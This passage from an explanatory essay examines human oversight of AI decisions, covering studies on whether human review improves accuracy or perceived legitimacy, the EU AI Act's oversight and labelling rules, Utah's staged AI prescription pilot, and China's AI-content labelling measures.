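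Combining people with AI improved on the people's performance when they were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who were worse than the AI at the task were also bad at judging when to overrule it. In a study of bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Combining people with AI also tended to work less well for making decisions than for creating content.

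The experiments in that review date from 2020 to 2023, but some later medical evidence is similar. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement.

As AI improves at a task, a person who reviews each decision is more likely to lower average accuracy. That person may still be worth having if they catch the rare mistakes that do the most harm, or can stop the system when something unusual happens. Average accuracy on ordinary cases is weak evidence of whether they can do either.

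### When the law requires a person

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight. The policies can then make matters worse by giving officials a reason to adopt a flawed algorithm and someone to blame when it fails. A human reviewer may also reassure the public without improving decisions.

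Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. A democratic body would then review the case before the agency could use the algorithm.

One reply is that oversight sometimes works. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a US child-welfare hotline where a technical fault caused a program to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They could compare the scores with the caller's account and other records, which many overseers don't have. A second reply is that a reviewer who misses most errors may still catch some, and that removing the reviewer leaves nobody to hear an appeal. Green's proposal is compatible with both replies because it would allow oversight wherever an agency can show that it helps.

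Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

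Article 14 therefore requires more than a signature, but it does not specify what share of errors an overseer should catch. It was due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but the EU's Council and Parliament agreed in 2026 to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

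### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can now do much of the checking. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Its proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can also arise with no outside force.

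Both results have versions that a computer can check. The mathematician or AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. The program applies the same test to a proof that took 88 hours as to one that took a lifetime, whoever wrote it. Readers don't need to look for signs of care or decide which pages to examine. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

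Even so, people disagree about who deserves the credit. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method for its September proof after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had given its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. The proof checker can't settle this, because it tests whether each step follows and has no record of where the idea came from. People would have to read dated drafts, messages and usage logs and decide whom to believe.

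## When the public accepts AI in use

A proof checker can settle whether a proof is correct, but most uses of AI have no such test. Suppose a state health programme uses AI to decide who gets a wheelchair, and it turns a woman down. She may think the refusal was a mistake. She may also object that nobody listened to her, or that nobody will answer for the decision if it was wrong. These complaints are about the outcome, the procedure and accountability, and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, making the system more accurate would not give her anyone to talk to.

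### Fair procedures

Procedural justice is how fairly an authority reaches a decision, whatever the result. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people are more willing to accept an unwelcome decision if the process was fair, which includes a chance to speak and respectful treatment. *Fair governance with humans and machines* argues that perceptions of procedural fairness could affect whether government by algorithm succeeds, because they influence whether people see a decision as legitimate and comply with it.

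Outcomes also affect acceptance. Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, cite research in which people who disagreed with a court's rulings tended to think the court less legitimate. People may also call a procedure unfair because they lost.

Government use of AI can increase people's trust while making them feel less in control. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment on AI in tax, welfare and law enforcement. People who read about the benefits of AI in routine tasks trusted the government more than people who read about purely human management, but they felt less in control. When the researchers drew attention to the risks of delegating to AI, between 65.6% and 70.5% of people wanted less of it, depending on the risk.

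### The same decision by a person or a program

Waldman and Martin asked 294 Americans to rate short descriptions of public decisions made by a computer program, and another 305 to rate similar decisions made by groups of people. The decisions were about which potholes to fix, which schools to fund, where police should patrol, which health services patients should receive and which prisoners to release on parole. Every description gave an error rate between 10% and 50%. Participants rated how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate on a slider from −100 to 100.

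In each program description, the organisation also told citizens about the program, hired a professional to oversee the decision, or did neither.

| Who made the decision | Average legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| Program, with a professional hired to oversee it | 8.9 |
| Program, with citizens told about it | −3.9 |
| Group of people | −8.7 |
| Program, with no notice or oversight | −26.4 |

The program with an overseer was the only arrangement with a positive average. Some of its lead over people deciding alone came from the data behind the decisions. Human decision-makers scored 23 points lower, and programs 8 points lower, when the description said that the decision relied on people's online browsing. The result therefore doesn't show that people generally prefer a supervised program to an official.

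The overseer mattered more when the decision was serious. Compared with telling citizens about the program, hiring an overseer added 19 points for parole, 17 for police patrols and 13 for health services. For potholes it added about 2, which could be due to chance.

Waldman and Martin's participants punished mistakes by people more heavily than mistakes by programs. Each 10-point rise in the error rate lowered the legitimacy of human decision-makers by 14.8 points and that of programs by 10.8. Dietvorst's participants were less forgiving of a model than of a person, but they were choosing a forecaster, not judging public authorities. People may blame an official for a careless mistake in a way they don't blame a program, yet still prefer that the official decide.

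Other studies find less acceptance of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a German experiment by Starke and Lünich in which participants saw AI as a less legitimate decision-maker than humans. They considered it more legitimate when it supported people instead of replacing them, but consistently rejected fully autonomous decisions.

People can prefer a human decision-maker even when an AI performs equally well. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked British adults whether a public servant or an AI program should decide claims for Universal Credit, the country's main welfare benefit. When the two were equally fast and accurate, the average answer was 45.4 on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). This slight preference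 for people (d = −0.16) is algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

On average, British participants would accept a rise of 5 percentage points in wrongful rejections from AI if it gave a decision one week sooner. In a similar study of Americans, who faced a longer wait, the figure was 2.4 points. Benefit claimants were less willing than non-claimants to use AI, by 5.7 points in Britain and 5.9 in the United States.

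Dong and colleagues also asked claimants and non-claimants to predict each other's answers, and in Britain paid them for accuracy. British claimants predicted well, but non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 4.2 points. Claimants were only about a fifth of the representative American sample, so an agency that surveys the whole population could easily miss the difference between the groups and adopt a system that the people who depend on it don't want.

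### Whether a human reviewer makes a decision legitimate

Waldman and Martin's results seem to support the claim that human involvement makes an AI decision legitimate. Compared with notice alone, adding a human overseer raised perceived legitimacy by 11.1 points, slightly more than a 10-point cut in the program's error rate did.

But participants were not told whether the overseer, a professional hired by the organisation, could change a decision. The error rate was also set independently of oversight, so a program with an overseer could still be wrong 30% of the time. Participants may have assumed that the overseer would correct those errors, or the presence of a person may have been enough to reassure them.

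The experiment measured only perceived legitimacy. Whether the decision deserved acceptance depends on what the reviewer can do. Green's concern about human oversight applies here, since an agency could gain public acceptance by hiring a reviewer who rarely changes anything.

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for holding AI applications to account, distinguishes ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence and reasoning. It notes that ceremonial review tends to replace substantive review when reviewers are overloaded or the AI's output is fluent. A substantive reviewer could read the wheelchair applicant's medical records and grant her request, while a ceremonial reviewer can only sign the refusal. The signature gives her someone to complain to, but it may also put the blame on an employee who had no real chance to prevent the mistake.

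### Whether the public can tell the difference

People can only prefer substantive review if they know how much the reviewer does. In December 2019, for *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked 2,143 people in Britain to choose between pairs of systems for deciding applications for work visas and parking permits. An administrator processed the application in every system, but the researchers told respondents what share of the decision the algorithm made, from 25% to 100%. At 100%, the administrator had no say in the decision.

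For visas, and for parking permits based on where people lived, participants preferred systems in which the administrator made 75% of the decision. For permits based on need and caring responsibilities, they preferred to limit the administrator's share to 25%. Perhaps they worried that officials with more discretion would be inconsistent or play favourites, although the study did not test this.

Participants can therefore respond to whether a reviewer has influence or is a reviewer in name only, at least when someone explains the difference. This difference mattered much less to them than accuracy or cost, and more human involvement generally didn't make up for a system's other faults.

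Horvath and colleagues also found that people preferred systems that allowed appeals. Dong and colleagues told some of their British participants that claimants could ask a person to reconsider an unfair rejection. They believed this, but it did not reliably change their willingness to use AI. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, the information slightly increased trust.

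The two results are compatible. Horvath's participants chose between AI systems, and a right of appeal is a good reason to prefer one to another. Dong's participants chose between AI and a public servant. If people assume that they can also challenge a public servant's decision, a right of appeal gives the AI no advantage.

A more direct test would describe the same welfare program to three groups and vary only what they learn about the reviewer. The first group would learn that a caseworker signs each decision after a few seconds and never changes it. The second would learn that the caseworker reads the file and overturns some decisions. The third would learn only that "a caseworker reviews every decision", which is often all the public learns. If the third group rated the program as highly as the second, people would be giving credit for work that may not happen.

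Agencies could give the public better evidence by publishing how often reviewers change decisions and how often an independent audit finds mistakes. If an audit finds that the program got 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and reviewers had changed five of the 1,000, then they caught at most 5% of the mistakes. The number of changes alone would be hard to interpret, because reviewers of an excellent program would also change few decisions.

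### Utah's acne prescriptions

The human review of an AI system can change while the system is in use, as in a pilot in Utah. Since October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has prescribed acne treatments to adults there without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the system as working under physician oversight. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) describes three stages, each with a different kind of review.

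| Patients | What doctors check | What the check can change |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it | The prescription itself |
| Up to 500 in the second stage | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A treatment that may have started |
| Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or referral to a doctor | Mostly how the system treats future patients |

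"Physician oversight" is a fair description of all three stages, but in the last one a doctor may never see a particular patient's case. The sample is meant to show whether the system is getting worse. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 are wrong, a 10% sample will include one of the wrong ones on average, and will miss all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Patients can also message a doctor at any time, which may help them more than the sample does.

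To move to the next stage, the company must show 95% agreement with doctors and no serious harm to patients, and get written approval from the state. Automation bias could inflate the agreement figure unless the doctors choose a treatment before they see the AI's recommendation.

Meeting the harm target in only 100 patients is also weak evidence of safety. Even if the treatment seriously harmed 3% of people, the first 100 patients would have about a 5% chance of including no cases. If 500 patients had no cases, the same calculation could rule out rates above about 0.6%. The small numbers are easier to accept because the treatments are low-risk. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and that anything other than a cream or similar treatment goes to its clinicians.

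The company's responsibility stays the same as the review is relaxed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for operating and monitoring the system and bars its terms of service from disclaiming legal liability for medical harm from the AI's output. Under the agreement, the state does not endorse the technology, and the company may not suggest that it does. A patient in the third stage therefore has less protection from a wrong prescription than one in the first, but can still hold the company liable.

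Utah had already faced opposition to an earlier pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board urged it to suspend the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That reason will no longer apply if the pilot reaches its third phase, in which doctors check only a random sample. The state will need evidence from the first two phases to justify the third.

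The state also invited the board to examine how often doctors disagreed with the AI and to comment on future pilots. According to KSL, board members then helped develop the acne pilot. This gives doctors more say in the procedure, though the board's role is advisory. Patients need different information, such as which stage they are in and whether a doctor has seen their prescription.

### When AI has already done the creative part

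Public acceptance can also mean willingness to take part. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) ran the same experiment with representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people in early 2025. Participants read that many people drink too little water and rated the same three slogans for a public health campaign. Half were told that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and the others that AI-powered marketing software had. At the end, everyone could suggest a slogan of their own.

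About 26% of people made a suggestion. The share was 3.4 percentage points lower in the AI group (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7 to 6.1), a fall of about 13%. The evidence comes mainly from the Netherlands, where the drop was about 4.5 points. In the United States it was less than 1 point and could have been due to chance, but so could the difference between the two countries.

People in the AI group also found the task slightly less meaningful (by 0.07 standard deviations) and rated the slogans as less creative and persuasive, so admiration for the AI's work doesn't explain why they held back. They may have felt that the creative part was finished, or that the organisers didn't much want human ideas. People may also be more willing to make an effort for someone who seems to have made one, as Buell and Norton's idea of reciprocity suggests. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

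Abel and Johnson found an apparently opposite effect. Among people who had agreed to copy out text to reach the end of a story, those who thought AI had written it copied about 19% more words. But only people who wanted the ending did that work, whereas the slogan study gave everyone the chance to contribute. Copying text is also different from contributing an idea.

The finding could matter for public consultations. If a council uses AI to draft three plans for a park and then asks residents for ideas, it might get fewer ideas than if a planner had drafted the plans. The effect could be smaller for a park because residents will have to live with the result, whereas nobody in the experiment had much at stake in a slogan about water. It could be larger if people came to think that AI would also read their comments. The experiment did not show whether the people who held back differed from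 those who contributed. If they were mostly people who distrust AI, the consultation would underrepresent the residents most likely to object.

A council could ask residents for ideas before showing them any drafts. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* recommends that employers make individual contributions visible and give workers real responsibility for the result. A council could similarly publish which comments changed the plan. The slogan experiment, which asked for ideas only after people had rated the slogans, provides no evidence for any of these measures.

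People may welcome AI more in a consultation when it helps them hear one another. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their experiences with a policy issue, and an interactive display shows those experiences beside predicted support for the policy. In an experiment with 181 people who all faced decisions they opposed, using the display increased perceived legitimacy, trust and understanding of others' views. This fits Tyler's finding that people accept losing more readily when the process is fair. But the benefit may have come from the stories themselves, and human interviewers might have collected them just as well.

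### Laws that require labels

Labelling laws respond to the public's wish to know who or what made something. In the European Union, the labelling duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The law that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems left their substance unchanged, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

Under Article 50, people must be able to know when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a customer service chatbot, unless it is obvious. Companies that provide generative AI must also mark its output in a form that software can detect, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. According to the law firm Cobalt, organisations that use AI to create deepfakes, or text about matters of public interest, must clearly disclose that they used it.

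The duty to disclose AI-written text does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that checks an AI-written article and takes editorial responsibility for it therefore doesn't need to label it. This exception treats authorship mainly as responsibility, much as the medical journals do. But if the editor only glances at the article, readers get neither a label nor a useful check.

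China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* have been in force since 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content, including text, images, audio and video, and hidden labels in the file's data. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated. People who post such content must declare that it is AI-generated. Users can get content without a visible label from an AI service, but they must then label it themselves if they publish it.

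The Chinese rules therefore depend more on how something was made, while the European exception for text depends on who takes responsibility for it. Readers in China are told that an article came from AI even if it was carefully checked, but readers in Europe may not be. The Chinese approach also exposes more people to wrong labels, because a platform can mark a post as suspected AI content if it detects signs of AI use that the author hasn't declared.

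### A right to know, and its cost to honest people

The case for a right to know does not depend on whether labels help people judge accuracy. A person may want to know that a comforting message came from a machine, even though knowing tends to make it less comforting. The extra comfort does not justify deceiving them. Someone who learns that a program refused her claim can also ask for a human review or challenge the data the program used.

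People also seem to object to not being told about a program. In Waldman and Martin's experiment, programs that operated with neither notice nor oversight scored 22.5 points lower than programs that citizens were told about. However, the description of the programs without notice said that the organisation did not tell citizens, which may have made it sound secretive. Martin and Waldman's 2022 study of companies, *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate*, found that notices generally did not make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate.

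Labels disadvantage people who comply, because disclosing AI use lowers trust in them. Labels can also make concealment more rewarding as more people comply. Suppose that AI wrote 50 of 100 articles. If 30 of the 50 are labelled, 20 of the 70 unlabelled articles are by AI, or 29%. If 45 are labelled, only 5 of the 55 unlabelled articles are by AI, or 9%. Readers then have more reason to believe that an unlabelled article is human work, so each writer who still hides AI use gets more undeserved credit.

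This is as much an argument for enforcement as against labels. Automatic software marks reduce the need to rely on writers' honesty, but *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026) warns that image and video editing tools can alter or remove them. Marks on text are even harder to preserve, since people can retype or paraphrase it.

A right to know also requires accurate labels. A generic "AI-generated" label misleads readers who think it means that AI did everything, as Altay and Gilardi's readers apparently did. Helberger and colleagues suggest disclosing how AI was used, what sources it drew on and which editorial standards apply. More detail would also be fairer to honest writers, who could show what they did themselves, though a long notice is easier to ignore.

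A useful notice to the wheelchair applicant would say that a program had recommended the refusal, that a named caseworker had read her file and could have overruled it, and how to appeal. A line saying only that the agency used AI would tell her little. The fuller notice would take more effort to write, and the agency could write it truthfully only if the caseworker had read the file.
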